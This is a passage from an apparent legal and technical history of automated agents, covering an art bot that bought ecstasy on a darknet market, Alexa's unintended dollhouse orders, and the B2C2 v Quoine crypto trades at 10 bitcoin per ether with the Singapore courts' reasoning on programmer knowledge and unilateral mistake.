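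The artists had authorised this purchase, in the ordinary sense of the word, by letting the bot buy anything on one market for up to 100 dollars, once a week. The pills came from that market and cost less than 50 dollars. An item for 150 dollars, or a second item in the same week, would have been unauthorised. Of the four situations in which a bot can disappoint its owner, this is the one where the owner has deliberately left the choice to the program.

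The artists agreed. "We are responsible for everything the bot does, as we executed the code", they told the Guardian, in a passage that Sophos quotes. Their lawyer read the Swiss constitution as giving freedom to art in the public interest, and they expected this to protect them.

Vice reported that the artists also knew they couldn't rule out every risk but expected the 100-dollar budget to limit what the bot could buy. The budget did limit the quantity, but it did very little to restrict the kind of goods. The mutual fund group had also left out a limit in 2010, when it tied its sales to volume and set no price, but the artists left the kind of goods open on purpose.

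The random draw makes the bot a poor example of a deterministic algorithm, since the artists could not have worked out from the code what any one parcel would hold. What they could have predicted was the season as a whole. Suppose that a share *p* of the items the bot could afford were drugs, and that it picked each item with equal chance. The probability of at least one drug purchase in 12 weeks is then

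1 − (1 − *p*)¹².

If 5 percent of the listings were for drugs, the chance of at least one drug purchase in 12 was about 46 percent. At 10 percent it was about 72 percent, and at 20 percent about 93 percent. Nobody has published the real share. One drug purchase out of 12 suggests that it was not huge, although The World's reporter looked at the site and thought it was mostly about drugs. If counterfeits and contraband also count, the artists could be almost certain of getting something illegal, though they couldn't know what or when.

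### Can there be a crime without a criminal?

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, had been thinking about such purchases before this one happened. He started from a harmless program by the developer Darius Kazemi that bought random things on Amazon. Kazemi liked it when a forgotten order turned up a year later, "like a gift you bought yourself" (quoted in the blog post *Amazon Random Shopper*). Calo asked what would happen if a bot like that bought something illegal, and *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015) gives the example of Nazi memorabilia in France.

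A crime commonly requires mens rea, a guilty state of mind. A court asks whether the defendant intended the result, knew of it, or at least had reason to know. The owner of a bot that shops at random can truthfully deny intent and knowledge. As Calo wrote in *A Robot Really Committed A Crime*, "she intended to surprise herself, not to purchase contraband". The program has no state of mind, and Calo sees little to gain from pretending that it does. So there may be an illegal purchase, and perhaps even a victim, without anyone who committed the crime.

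I find the argument persuasive for Kazemi's bot but much less so for the artists'.

 Someone who shops at random on Amazon has little reason to expect contraband, whereas on Agora it was ordinary stock.

Gizmodo's *If Your Robot Buys Illegal Drugs, Have You Committed a Crime?* quotes Calo making much the same point after the hypothetical had come true. He thought the artists would have an argument under an American law against buying drugs "knowingly", but that a court might well convict them under one against buying drugs "recklessly", because they could be "substantially certain" that something unlawful would happen. Roughly, a person is reckless if he knows of a serious and unjustified risk and takes it anyway. The artists knew of the risk, because they had asked a lawyer about it before the show opened, including what might happen to gallery staff who collected a parcel of drugs from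 the post office.

Calo went further and said that leaving the bot on the darknet until it produced contraband "seems hard to distinguish from intent". That probably overstates it, because the bot bought on a weekly schedule and kept shopping for about a month after the pills arrived. Its owners may have hoped for something scandalous, but Calo himself noted that wanting a bad outcome isn't a crime.

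A simpler answer to the puzzle doesn't depend on recklessness. Whatever the artists knew when the bot paid, they knew what they had once they opened the envelope. They announced on their blog that ten ecstasy pills had arrived, and then they exhibited them. If the charge is possession, the bot's random choice doesn't matter, because the relevant acts happened after delivery and people carried them out. According to Vice, prosecutors were in fact investigating possession. Weisskopf objected that "we never possessed the drugs", arguing that possession usually means the police find them in somebody's pocket. That argument is weakened by the group's earlier statement to the Guardian that it was the legal owner of the pills.

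Possession offences don't cover every case. If Kazemi's bot bought an illegal knife and he called the police as soon as he opened the parcel, he would hardly have possessed it in any blameworthy sense, and he would not have been reckless. But someone would still have sold an illegal knife to a paying buyer. For cases like this, Calo suggests a new minor offence of putting into play a technology that is physically capable of causing a specific harm, if that harm then occurs. It would require no guilty state of mind. The offence might deter people from releasing bots without a good reason, but it would also punish Kazemi for bad luck, and most people would probably think that calling the police was all one could ask of him.

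### What the prosecutor decided

The prosecutor brought no charge, on the grounds that possessing the ecstasy was "a reasonable means for the purpose of sparking public debate" about the questions the exhibition raised. The prosecutor also found that the public interest in those questions outweighed the small risk that the pills on display might endanger someone. The artists quoted this reasoning on their blog, and The Independent's *Art robot that buys MDMA released by authorities* reproduces the passage.

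The artists were safe from prosecution and had their work back. They announced that they and the bot "have been cleared of all charges", but nobody had charged them, and no court heard the case. Weisskopf had told Vice that going to court might be really interesting, and a ruling might have answered Calo's puzzle.

The quoted grounds concern possessing and exhibiting the pills, not whether the purchase was a crime or whether it matters that a random draw made it. The prosecutor seems to have assumed that the possession was a human act that needed justifying, and found the justification in the value of the exhibition. A person who ran the same bot at home for fun could not have used that justification. Vice read a great deal into a decision not to prosecute one small exhibition when it wrote that the decision had made it legal for artists to buy drugs for use as art. The decision also didn't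 vindicate the artists' complaint about the seizure, since the prosecutor had by then destroyed the pills, as the office had intended from the start.

British law might have treated the artists, who lived in London, differently. The Guardian had asked Britain's National Crime Agency about the bot. An agency spokesman called the question "very unusual" and said that buying ecstasy was obviously illegal in Britain, and that criminal liability would depend on the case. According to Sophos, the artists planned to show the bot in London from 11 December 2015, where it would shop on a different market.

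### A dollhouse in Dallas

The artists wanted their bot to buy things, but in January 2017 a family in Dallas received a large dollhouse, worth about 160 dollars, and four pounds of sugar cookies that neither parent had ordered. CNN's *Who needs Santa?* reported that their six-year-old daughter said she had been talking about a dollhouse and cookies to Alexa, the voice assistant in Amazon's Echo speakers.

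It is less clear how the order went through. The Register's *TV anchor says live on-air 'Alexa, order me a dollhouse'* (2017) quoted the girl's words from the parents' Amazon account as "Can you play dollhouse with me and get me a dollhouse?" But in a video of the log reviewed by fact-checkers at Snopes, Alexa seemed to reply that it couldn't find the answer. The fact-checkers tried the sentence and several variations on two devices, and Alexa didn't offer to sell them a dollhouse. It seemed to do so only when they used the word "order", and then it showed the item and its price and asked them to confirm.

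Amazon told Adweek that the story was most probably false, because the girl would have had to make four mistakes by ordering two items and confirming each. Amazon had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the parents said the goods were on their doorstep. Most likely, the girl said more than the one sentence everybody quoted. She would not have seen the four steps as mistakes, because a six-year-old who has asked for a dollhouse will say yes when a machine offers her one.

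The evidence for the second half of the story is much weaker. On 5 January a San Diego television station reported on the family, and its anchor Jim Patton said, "I love the little girl, saying 'Alexa ordered me a dollhouse.'" Viewers complained that their Echos had treated this as a command and tried to order dollhouses. According to some later accounts, the devices did buy them, and one reader asked Snopes about "hundreds" of orders.

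In The Verge's *Amazon’s Alexa started ordering people dollhouses after hearing its name on TV* (2017), Patton said that the station had received a handful of reports of attempted orders and that he didn't think any had gone through. He had personally seen one other email. Snopes could not find any viewer who had received a dollhouse, and a source told Adweek that there had been no surge in orders. That leaves one confirmed purchase in Dallas and none in San Diego. The complaints are still believable because a television can easily wake an Echo, but the broadcast would also have had to include a "yes" at the right moment to complete an order.

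Unlike the artists' bot and the camera dealer's program, Alexa took instructions from strangers. This hardly fits any of the four situations, because the instructions were not the owner's. The parents had perhaps never thought of the speaker as a way to spend their money. Amazon offered free returns on physical goods, but the parents gave the dollhouse to a children's hospital and set up a code for future purchases.

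### Who may say yes to Alexa

At the time, Amazon turned voice purchasing on by default, and the devices did not distinguish one person from another (Hackett, 2017, *Amazon Echo's Alexa Went Dollhouse Crazy*). Owners could use the Alexa app to turn voice purchasing off or require a spoken four-digit code (Fortune, 2017). The code would prevent a television from placing an order, but a child who overheard it could still use it.

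Amazon's current help page *Turn Alexa Voice Purchasing On or Off* still explains how to let "No one" buy by voice, and *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa* still recommends a code to prevent accidental orders. According to *Place Orders with Alexa*, saying "order" and a product's name now puts a selection in the owner's cart, and Alexa then prompts her to complete the order. For some items she has to finish in the app or on the website.

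The main addition is a setting that accepts orders only from voices the device recognises, with a list of household members who may buy. This addresses the fault in Dallas, where the device confirmed that somebody wanted the dollhouse but didn't check whether that person was allowed to buy it. The owner still has to turn the setting on, and according to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*, it doesn't cover digital purchases such as Kindle books, films and Alexa "skills", the add-ons that give the assistant new functions. Tom's Guide has published advice from a parent whose children had used Alexa to make one such purchase, the Extreme Fart Extension.

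## April 2017: how two programs traded ether at 250 times the market rate

In April 2017, B2C2's trading program sold 309.2518 ether on the Quoine exchange for about 3,092.5 bitcoin. At the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, the sale would have brought in about 12.4 bitcoin. Quoine's own software placed the buy orders in the names of two customers who knew nothing about them.

The fullest account comes from the trial judge, Thorley (2019), who heard from both companies' programmers and from an expert on each side who had studied B2C2's code. In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd*, he traced the trades to routine security work six days earlier.

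### A password change and six quiet days

Quoine ran the exchange and was its main market maker. Its Quoter Program collected prices from four other exchanges and used them to post offers to buy and sell. Mario Gomez Lozada, the company's chief technology officer, estimated that Quoine made around 98 percent of the market-making trades.

On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed the login passwords for several critical systems but, through an oversight, did not make the matching changes to the Quoter Program. The program could no longer fetch outside prices, so it stopped posting new offers for ether against bitcoin. The failure would normally have produced an error message, but that notification was switched off. Quoine's staff therefore received no warning like the one Knight Capital's staff had overlooked, and they learned of the failure only after the trades of 19 April.

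The market kept working for a while because Quoine's old offers were still in the order book. Few people were trading ether for bitcoin there, but each purchase used up some of the remaining offers, and few new ones replaced them. By the evening of 19 April the book was what Lozada called "abnormally thin".

B2C2 did not notice either. It traded on 15 exchanges, with up to ten currency pairs on some of them, and this was one of its smaller markets. Its only human traders were its two founders, who watched the trades from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. GMT and left the program running unattended overnight.

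B2C2 had also changed its program's settings on 13 April. Quoine's expert, Vikram Kapoor, suspected that the change was meant to exploit the shortage of offers, although he had not been able to see the code for it. Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 founder who wrote almost all of the software, said that it was a routine adjustment to how much of each currency the firm kept on the exchange. Thorley believed him, partly because B2C2's expert, Alexis Atkinson, found that the program had run at the same speed before and after the change.

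### How a thin book creates a loss

The two customers were Pulsar Trading Capital, a trading firm, and a man named Yu Tomita. Both had borrowed ether from Quoine, so they would have to buy ether at some point to pay it back. Quoine's platform constantly calculated whether they could afford to. The Singapore Court of Appeal described the calculation, which amounts to

profit or loss = ether borrowed × (price when the position opened − price of closing it now).

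The platform worked out the closing price by simulating a purchase from the offers in its own order book. That is sensible when the book is full, because it shows what the borrower would really have to pay. But suppose that a trader borrowed 100 ether when the price was 0.04, and that the book now holds only these offers:

| Price asked (bitcoin) | Ether on offer | Cost (bitcoin) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 30 | 1.2 |
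| 0.10 | 50 | 5 |
| 1.00 | 20 | 20 |

Buying back 100 ether would cost 26.2 bitcoin, or 0.262 each on average. The platform therefore calculates a loss of 100 × (0.262 − 0.04) = 22.2 bitcoin, even if ether still costs 0.04 everywhere else. If the trader has put up 10 bitcoin as collateral, the platform closes the position with a market order in the same thin book, and the trader actually pays those prices.

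Something similar happened to Pulsar. One of its founders, whom the judgments call Mr Tseung, said the closure alarmed and surprised him because Pulsar had not borrowed much.

### From 0.04 to 10 bitcoin

At 11:29:35 p.m. GMT on 19 April, B2C2 sold 46.8384 ether for 0.0397 bitcoin each, a normal price. An earlier ruling in the same case, *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (Thorley, 2017), records this sale. At 11:31 p.m., already the next morning in Singapore, the platform began to close Pulsar's position.

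Its market orders worked their way up the order book:

| When | Price paid (bitcoin per ether) | Multiple of 0.04 | Who was selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.31 p.m. | 0.03944 to 0.04233 | about 1 | Quoine (old offers) and Pulsar |
| After those ran out | 0.05 to 1 | 1.25 to 25 | Other traders, and Pulsar once |
| From 11.52 p.m. | 9.99999 and 10 | 250 | B2C2 |

Pulsar appears among the sellers because it had its own offers in the order book, and the platform made it buy some of the ether from itself.

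The prices up to 1 bitcoin were already absurd, though lower than B2C2's. Thorley thought that the thin book was causing other traders' programs to raise their asking prices, though he could not tell exactly why. Other programs therefore behaved strangely that night too, though B2C2's was an extreme case.

B2C2's first offer at the new price also came late, about twenty minutes after the closure began. B2C2 had recently sold a lot of ether on other exchanges, and its program was holding back sell orders on Quoine to limit risk. When it resumed at 11:52:52 p.m., nobody else was offering ether for less, and the rest of Pulsar's closing order traded against B2C2's offers. The platform closed Tomita's position at 11:53 and bought ether from B2C2 for him as well. B2C2 placed the last of its seven orders at the new price at 11:54:33. It had sent 12,617 orders to this market during the day, and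 only 15 had traded.

Quoine initially gave a different account. In an affidavit of October 2017, Lozada said that the Quoter Program had failed after 11.30 p.m. on 19 April and that B2C2's high prices had made the platform close the two positions, which would mean that B2C2's program had triggered the closures it profited from. By the trial it was clear that the Quoter Program had failed on 13 April and that the closure of Pulsar's position had begun before B2C2 offered anything at 10 bitcoin. Thorley attributed the earlier account to a lack of investigation and did not think Lozada had meant to mislead anyone.

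Tomita's case is less clear. The platform closed his position a minute after B2C2's first order, and its calculation would have included any offer in the order book at that time. Thorley nevertheless found that B2C2's orders had not caused either borrower's collateral to fall short. He called the details of Tomita's trades "a little more complicated" and noted that nobody had suggested they made a difference.

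### The 20 best orders and two spare prices

B2C2's program normally tried to improve slightly on the best price in the market while keeping a minimum gap between the prices at which it bought and sold. The part that produced its starting prices was called PureQuote, and it worked roughly like this:

1. Copy the 20 best prices on each side of the exchange's order book.
2. Leave out any that belong to very small orders.
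3. Add two preset prices to each side of the copy.
4. Calculate a price to buy at and a price to sell at, and pass both on to the next part of the program.

The preset prices in step 3 were the deep prices, which for ether were 10 bitcoin on the selling side and 0.00001 on the buying side. On an ordinary day they had no effect, because an offer at 10 bitcoin came last in a list of offers near 0.04. If the book was empty or held only tiny orders, the program had only the deep prices to calculate from. Some of B2C2's offers stood at 9.99999 bitcoin, most likely because the program was slightly undercutting its own deep price.

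Boonen could have written a rule that stopped the program when it ran out of prices. But he had designed it to run day and night without supervision, and a stop at midnight might have lasted until one of the founders looked at a screen the next morning. The later parts of the program also required both a buying price and a selling price, so with no offers to sell in the book, the rule would have needlessly stopped B2C2 from buying too. Atkinson called the deep prices an example of defensive programming, which means writing software to keep running in conditions its author did not foresee.

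B2C2's program stayed in the market, unlike the market makers who withdrew during the 2010 crash, but its offer at 250 times the going rate was of no use to a borrower who needed ether. Kapoor called the deep prices stub quotes, in a passage that Thorley excluded from evidence. In both years, software executed trades at placeholder prices once the serious offers had gone.

### Why the deep price was 10

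When Boonen wrote the program in 2014, he set the deep selling price close to infinity. He later replaced it with a smaller but still very large number that applied to every currency pair. For ether and bitcoin, that number happened to be about 50 bitcoin per ether.

In June 2016 he reorganised the code to make it clearer and safer. B2C2 had begun trading bitcoin against the South African rand, which was much more volatile than the dollar, and he worried that the general number might not protect the firm if the rand moved sharply. He therefore gave each currency pair its own deep price and chose 10 for ether.

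Boonen said he wanted a deep price high enough that B2C2 "would not regret" a trade, since the program would be selling when it could not determine what ether was worth. If he had chosen 0.1 and the real price had jumped overnight from 0.04 to 0.4, B2C2 would have sold ether for a quarter of its value. He wanted a large margin because he considered ether, still very new in 2016, the riskier of the two currencies.

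He gave two reasons for not leaving the price at 50. First, an exchange might reject an offer that high, and the rejection could interrupt the program, which the deep prices were meant to prevent. Second, he used the deep price as a limit in case the market moved violently or another part of B2C2's software had a bug. He thought ether would almost certainly never reach 50, so a limit set there would give no real protection.

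Kapoor saw the change as a sign that Boonen wanted the offers to trade, because an exchange was more likely to accept 10 than 50. Boonen agreed that acceptance had been one of his reasons. But he denied hoping for "obscene profit", and told the court that "that deep price stuff is minor" compared with the rest of his code. Thorley accepted his explanation. He found that Boonen's main aim was to protect B2C2's system, though Boonen had also wanted a profit rather than a loss if something very unusual happened.

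I think we can infer little about his motives from the change, because it made the trades less profitable than they could have been. Quoine's exchange had no check that rejected abnormal prices, so an offer at 50 bitcoin per ether would presumably have traded just as easily. The same 309.2518 ether would then have sold for about 15,463 bitcoin instead of 3,092.5.

### A size check that ignored the price

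B2C2's program limited the size of its orders. Before sending an order to sell ether, it multiplied the quantity by the firm's own estimate of what one ether was worth, then 50 dollars. If the result was above a set amount, the program did not send the order.

The seven orders sold about 44 ether each on average, slightly less than B2C2's ordinary sale at 11:29 p.m. For the size check, 44 ether were worth about 2,200 dollars. At 10 bitcoin each they would bring in 440 bitcoin, or about 528,000 dollars at the 1,200 dollars per bitcoin that B2C2 used internally. For all the disputed trades together, the two methods give very different values:

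- by the size check: 309.2518 × 50 ≈ 15,463 dollars
- by the price in the orders: 3,092.5 × 1,200 ≈ 3.71 million dollars

The second figure agrees with The Block's *Crypto market maker B2C2 wins case against Quoine over multimillion-dollar bitcoin trade*, which put the profit at 3.7 million dollars at the time.

Boonen's check ignored the order's own price for a good reason, since prices on the market he was about to send the order to could be wrong. If a faulty price had made ether look almost worthless, a check based on that price would have let the program sell a huge quantity. His check limited how much ether B2C2 could sell by mistake, but not how much bitcoin it could receive.

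On the buying side, the program instead had a minimum order value of about 20 dollars, to avoid cluttering the exchange with tiny orders. At the deep buying price of 0.00001 bitcoin, one ether cost little more than a cent, so only an order for more than 1,600 ether would have reached the minimum. When Kapoor simulated an empty order book, the program sent the offer to sell at 10 bitcoin but not the offer to buy, which was too small.

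Kapoor found this one-sidedness suspicious. Boonen accepted that he could have capped the amount of bitcoin a sale brought in, but had not. He seems to have had little reason to, since, as Thorley observed, a cap would have protected the borrowers at B2C2's expense.

### Paying with bitcoin that did not exist

Pulsar had 13.5 bitcoin in its account on 19 April, according to Tseung. The platform deducted more than 3,000 and credited them to B2C2, leaving Pulsar with a large negative balance.

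Lozada blamed this on poor design. The exchange handled ordinary trades and trades with borrowed money in the same market. When it matched a forced closure with B2C2's ordinary offer, it did not check whether the borrower could pay. It "just forced the transfer of non-existing assets", he told the court. When B2C2's lawyer asked whether this was a bug, Lozada first said that it was, but eventually called it a design oversight. He said the programmers had built what the designers specified, but the designers had forgotten this case. He agreed that the software had matched the orders as designed.

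At the market rate, 13.5 bitcoin would have bought about 338 ether, more than the two borrowers together received from B2C2, but at 10 bitcoin each it would have bought only 1.35. Even if the platform had checked the balance, Pulsar could have lost everything in its account for that 1.35 ether, but it would not also have owed thousands of bitcoin.

### The missing checks

Thorley listed seven errors and omissions without which Quoine would have avoided liability, or very likely would have. All of them were Quoine's.

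| What Quoine lacked | What it would have changed |
|---|---|
| Correct login details for the Quoter Program | Quoine would have gone on offering ether near 0.04 |
| An error message when the program failed | Staff could have repaired it during the six days |
| A halt to trading when the order book was empty | The closing orders would have had to wait |
| A block on offers at abnormal prices | B2C2's offers would never have entered the book |
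| A price range for forced closures | The platform would have stopped buying soon after Quoine's old offers ran out |
| A check that the borrower had the money | Pulsar could have lost only what it held |
| A contract term allowing Quoine to cancel abnormal trades | The trades would have happened, but Quoine could have reversed them |

A halt that applied only to an empty book might have failed, because a single absurd offer would have meant the book was no longer empty. A price range for forced closures looks like the best of these safeguards, since it would have worked whatever had caused the shortage of offers. With a limit of 10 percent above the usual 0.04, for example, the platform could not have paid more than 0.044. Quoine's platform had no limits like the price bands on American stock exchanges.

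Lozada conceded that Quoine could have taken many of these steps. Quoine had been considering the contract term, which some other exchanges already had, and added it in September 2017, five months after the trades.

B2C2, whose program made the offers, could also have prevented the trades with a rule that stopped the program or a limit on the bitcoin it received, but it had no financial reason to add such checks for the borrowers' sake. The borrowers had no warning that their positions would be closed and no say over the price, so they could only have protected themselves by borrowing less or not at all. They had the most to lose and depended on Quoine to install checks.

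### The next morning

At 6.15 a.m. on 20 April, Boonen emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". He later testified that the trades surprised him and that he first considered an error on the exchange or in his own system. When he found no apparent error in either, he said, he thought something incredible must have happened in the market overnight. But the email suggests he was at least fairly sure the trouble was at Quoine.

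Lozada decided to cancel the trades, with what the Singapore Court of Appeal called the "strenuous encouragement" of Pulsar. Quoine took the bitcoin out of B2C2's account and put the ether back.

B2C2's program was built to balance the firm's holdings, so it began selling the more than 3,000 bitcoin it had suddenly acquired. By the time Quoine cancelled the trades, the program had sold slightly under a third of them on nine exchanges, and the cancellation could not undo those sales. B2C2 was in much the same position as a trader in the 2010 crash who had resold cheap shares before an exchange cancelled his purchase, though B2C2 had paid far less than the market rate for what it resold. The judgments don't record the prices of these sales, and nobody argued that the sales were a reason to let the original trades stand.

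Thorley counted seven disputed trades, while the appeal court counted 13. The totals are identical, so the courts agreed on what had changed hands. Probably Thorley counted B2C2's orders and the appeal court counted the matches that filled them. If B2C2 offers 40 ether and two closing orders take 20 each, the exchange records one order from B2C2 but two trades. Neither court explained the difference, but the 2017 ruling and the dissenting judge on appeal both refer to seven orders.

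### Whose wishes were defeated?

B2C2 had little reason to object to the trades until Quoine cancelled them. Boonen had not expected anyone to buy ether at 10 bitcoin, but he had chosen a price at which he would be content to sell.

The borrowers did not want to pay 10 bitcoin for one ether. Tseung said that Pulsar had never contemplated trades so far from the market price, and Thorley accepted this. Unlike the camera dealer who left a minimum price out of her own rule, the borrowers had not written the program that bought for them. When they borrowed the ether, they agreed that Quoine's platform could close their positions, and it then bought ether in their names under rules that Quoine had stated badly.

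Quoine's wishes were the ones the software most clearly failed to carry out. A lender closes a borrower's position to get its money back before the collateral runs out. Here, Quoine's own broken program put a position under pressure, and Quoine's platform then closed it by paying hundreds of times what the ether was worth. If the trades stood and the borrowers could not pay, Quoine might have to cover the missing bitcoin. It would probably have been better off with no forced closures that night.

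Two of the situations described at the start of this history apply to Quoine. The closing rule told the platform to buy at the best available price, and Quoine had left out both a maximum price and a check on the borrower's funds. Someone rereading the rule on an ordinary day could well have noticed the omissions, since Tseung said trading platforms usually check a customer's balance. The Quoter Program's failure was closer to Knight Capital's missed server, because Quoine had changed its passwords and overlooked one program that used them.

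Quoine's computer had placed the orders, so Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge in the Singapore Court of Appeal, found it odd that the trial had concentrated on the borrowers' state of mind rather than Quoine's. He also wondered whether Quoine could have had even apparent authority to sell, on Pulsar's behalf, bitcoin that Pulsar did not own. The parties had not explored that question on appeal, and he did not pursue it.

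## 2019 and 2020: the courts decide whose knowledge counts when programs make a contract

Quoine had cancelled trades between its customers, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract. To win, Quoine needed either a term that allowed it to cancel or a legal reason why the trades could not stand. Thorley heard the case over five days in November 2018 and ruled for B2C2 in March 2019. The Singapore Court of Appeal heard Quoine's appeal in October 2019 and upheld the ruling on breach of contract in February 2020, by four votes to one.

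### "Irreversible" orders and a clause nobody would look for

The courts first had to decide who had traded with whom. B2C2 argued that Quoine was a party to every trade, buying from one customer and selling to the other. If so, the borrowers' mistakes would not have mattered, because B2C2 would not have traded with them. Both courts held that B2C2 had sold its ether directly to Pulsar and Tomita. Quoine had only provided the platform, and the Singapore Court of Appeal compared it to the operator of a messaging app. Quoine won this point, but it still had a separate contract with each customer, which governed its right to interfere.

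Under the contract, a filled order was "irreversible" once the exchange had notified the customer. Quoine argued that this restricted only its customers, but neither court found that distinction in the wording. Quoine also argued, as a fallback, that an unwritten term allowed it to reverse trades at abnormal prices after a technical failure. This failed because Singapore courts add a term only where the parties left a gap by overlooking an issue, and the clause already dealt with reversals.

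On 22 March 2017, four weeks before the trades, Quoine posted a risk statement on its website that seemed to cover them. In a passage on system failures, Quoine wrote that its system might produce an "aberrant value" for a price and that it might cancel a transaction based on one.

The main contract let Quoine change its terms "with or without providing notice", but Thorley held that customers still needed some way to learn of a change, because the same clause treated their continued use of the exchange as acceptance. Quoine had told nobody about the change. Its web page had the link to the risk statement at the bottom of one column and the link to the contract near the top of another, and nothing suggested that customers should read the two together. Thorley doubted that even the most diligent reader would have expected to find an amendment in a summary of risks. All five appeal judges agreed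 that the sentence had never become part of the contract.

The judges differed on whether the clause would have helped. Thorley thought it clear enough to enforce, since courts often have to decide how abnormal is too abnormal. The appeal majority thought it covered only cases where the system had produced a price the customer had not intended. On that reading, it did not cover B2C2's offers, because B2C2's program had calculated them correctly. The majority's reading is a better fit for the surrounding passage, which is about orders lost or delayed by a system failure.

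### Hare skins, laser printers and old oats

Quoine's main argument was that the borrowers had bought the ether by mistake. A mistake usually doesn't release a party from a contract, because the other party must be able to rely on what the first appeared to agree to. The doctrine of unilateral mistake makes an exception when the other party knew about the mistake.

In *Hartog v Colin and Shields*, an English case from 1939, a firm offered Argentine hare skins at a price per pound when it meant a price per piece. There were about three skins to the pound, so the buyer would have paid roughly a third of the intended price. The trade normally priced such skins by the piece, and the two sides had done so in their earlier negotiations. The judge found that the buyer could not reasonably have believed the sellers meant the offer, and refused to enforce the deal.

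Singapore's leading case began when an employee of Digilandmall, an online shop, accidentally changed the price of a laser printer from S$3,854 to S$66. By the time the company corrected the price the next morning, 784 people had ordered 4,086 printers. Filling those orders would have brought in about S$15.5 million less than selling the printers at the correct price. Several buyers, who had ordered hundreds of printers between them, sued. One had seen that the price was implausibly low and told friends, who also placed orders. In 2005 the country's highest court held that the buyers had known about the error and could not enforce the sales.

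That court distinguished the common law version of the defence from the version in equity, a body of rules that English judges developed to soften the common law where it produced unfair results.

| | Common law | Equity |
|---|---|---|
| What the other side knew | It actually knew of the mistake, or shut its eyes to the obvious | It should have known |
| What else the mistaken side must show | Nothing more | Unconscionable conduct, such as deliberately keeping quiet about a suspected mistake |
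| Effect on the contract | Void: it never existed | Voidable: it stands until a court sets it aside |

The difference between void and voidable matters most to outsiders. Suppose one of the buyers had received a printer for S$66 and sold it to a neighbour who knew nothing about the error. The neighbour might have to give the printer back if the first sale was void, but if it was only voidable, a court could protect him by refusing to undo the sale or by attaching conditions. It is less certain in English law that a mistake can make a contract voidable in equity. However, SCL's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen* explains that in both Singapore and England a contract can be void if one side knows that the other has made a sufficiently important mistake about a term.

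The words "about a term" exclude many mistakes. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer bought new oats that he believed were old. The sale would stand even if the farmer knew that the trainer had mistaken the oats for old ones, and would fail only if the farmer knew that the trainer thought he was being promised old oats.

An English court applied this strictly in 2008, in *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus*. An employee of one company agreed to settle a claim for a ship's delay, thinking that the ship had finished unloading on 13 October when it had finished on 24 October. An employee on the other side noticed the error and said nothing, but the settlement stood because the date was a reason for agreeing to it, not one of its terms.

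### The programmer's mind in place of the trader's

In the printer case, people had looked at an offer and recognised the mistake before accepting it. On 19 April 2017 programs made the trades without anyone checking them first, and Boonen, Lozada and the borrowers learned of them afterwards. B2C2 argued that only its knowledge at the moment of the contract counted. On that view, any trader could escape the doctrine by leaving the work to a program, because the trader would never know of a mistake when the contract was made.

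Quoine asked the court to imagine that the parties had met on the floor of an exchange that night. It argued that nobody would have agreed face to face to pay 10 bitcoin for one ether, and that B2C2 would have seen at once that a buyer who did so had made a mistake. Thorley called this approach "wholly artificial". The parties had chosen to trade through computers and knew that no human would take part, so he saw no sense in judging their contracts as if people had made them.

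Quoine also suggested treating the programs as legal agents. Thorley did not take up the suggestion, and compared the programs to a kitchen blender or a robot in a car factory. With a blender, the relevant knowledge is that of the cook who fills it and turns it on. But someone who starts a trading program may have no idea what it will do, and the programmer decided how it would behave. Thorley therefore held that a court should consider what the programmer knew and intended when he wrote the relevant part of the program. For the deep price of 10 bitcoin, that meant what Boonen knew and intended in June 2016, ten months before the trades.

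Thorley deliberately limited his ruling to the deterministic programs in the case. He expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that was creating artificial intelligence and could be said to "have a mind of its own". He quoted Lord Briggs, a British judge who had remarked in a patent case that courts can identify the governing mind of a corporation and would no doubt be able to do the same for robots. Neither judge explained how courts would do this. If a program learns its prices from data, its programmer may never have had an opinion about any of them.

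The outcome now depended on what Boonen had known. Thorley accepted that the borrowers had believed any trade would take place near the market price. He held that this was a mistake about a term of the contract, although Quoine's risk statement had warned that customers might have to trade at "a very unfavorable price". Boonen could have known of such a mistake in 2016 only if he had believed that nobody would ever pay 10 bitcoin except by mistake. He had thought such a trade unlikely, but he had not considered in detail how it might happen or ruled out an extraordinary event in the market.

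Thorley found this the most troubling part of the case, but decided that Boonen had no actual knowledge. He also rejected the equitable version of the argument, because Boonen's reasons for the deep price were rational and a reasonable person in his position could have shared them. He thought it was opportunistic but not "sinister" for Boonen to arrange to make a profit rather than a loss if something very unlikely happened.

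### What the appeal majority asked

Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon wrote for the four judges in the majority at the Singapore Court of Appeal. They agreed with Thorley's result but disagreed with him about the borrowers' mistake. They reasoned that the price was whatever the two programs arrived at, and that both programs had worked as intended. The borrowers had wrongly assumed that Quoine's platform would not fail, or that safeguards would stop trading if it did. Like the mistake about the unloading date in the shipping case, this was a mistake about the circumstances and not about a term of the contract.

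Menon compared Quoine to a person whose lie leads a buyer to overpay a seller. The buyer may have a complaint against the liar, but the seller, who had no part in the lie, can keep the benefit of the deal.

This part of the ruling probably matters more than the famous test that follows it. A market order contains no price, so its sender can hardly be mistaken about one. By the same reasoning, the investors whose stop-loss orders sold shares for a cent in 2010 were mistaken about the market, not about a term of the contract. As long as the programs on both sides work as written, anyone who trades by market order will find it difficult to use the common-law defence.

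The judges went on to consider what B2C2 knew, partly because they had left open whether equity might help with mistakes that are not about a term. They agreed with Thorley that the programmer's knowledge was what counted, and asked two questions about him:

1. Did he know, or should he have known, that the offer "would only ever be accepted by a party operating under a mistake"?
2. Was he acting to take advantage of such a mistake?

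The programmer need not have foreseen the particular mistake. The majority wrote that programmers "are not expected to be prophets" and that it is enough for them to have the relevant kind of mistake in mind.

The majority also counted knowledge gained after the programming, up to the moment of the contract, and included the knowledge of whoever was running the program. If Boonen had noticed on 17 April that Quoine's offers were running out, guessed that somebody would soon have to buy at any price, and left his program running for that reason, his innocent motives in 2016 would not have protected B2C2. Quoine had no evidence that he or anyone else at B2C2 had noticed.

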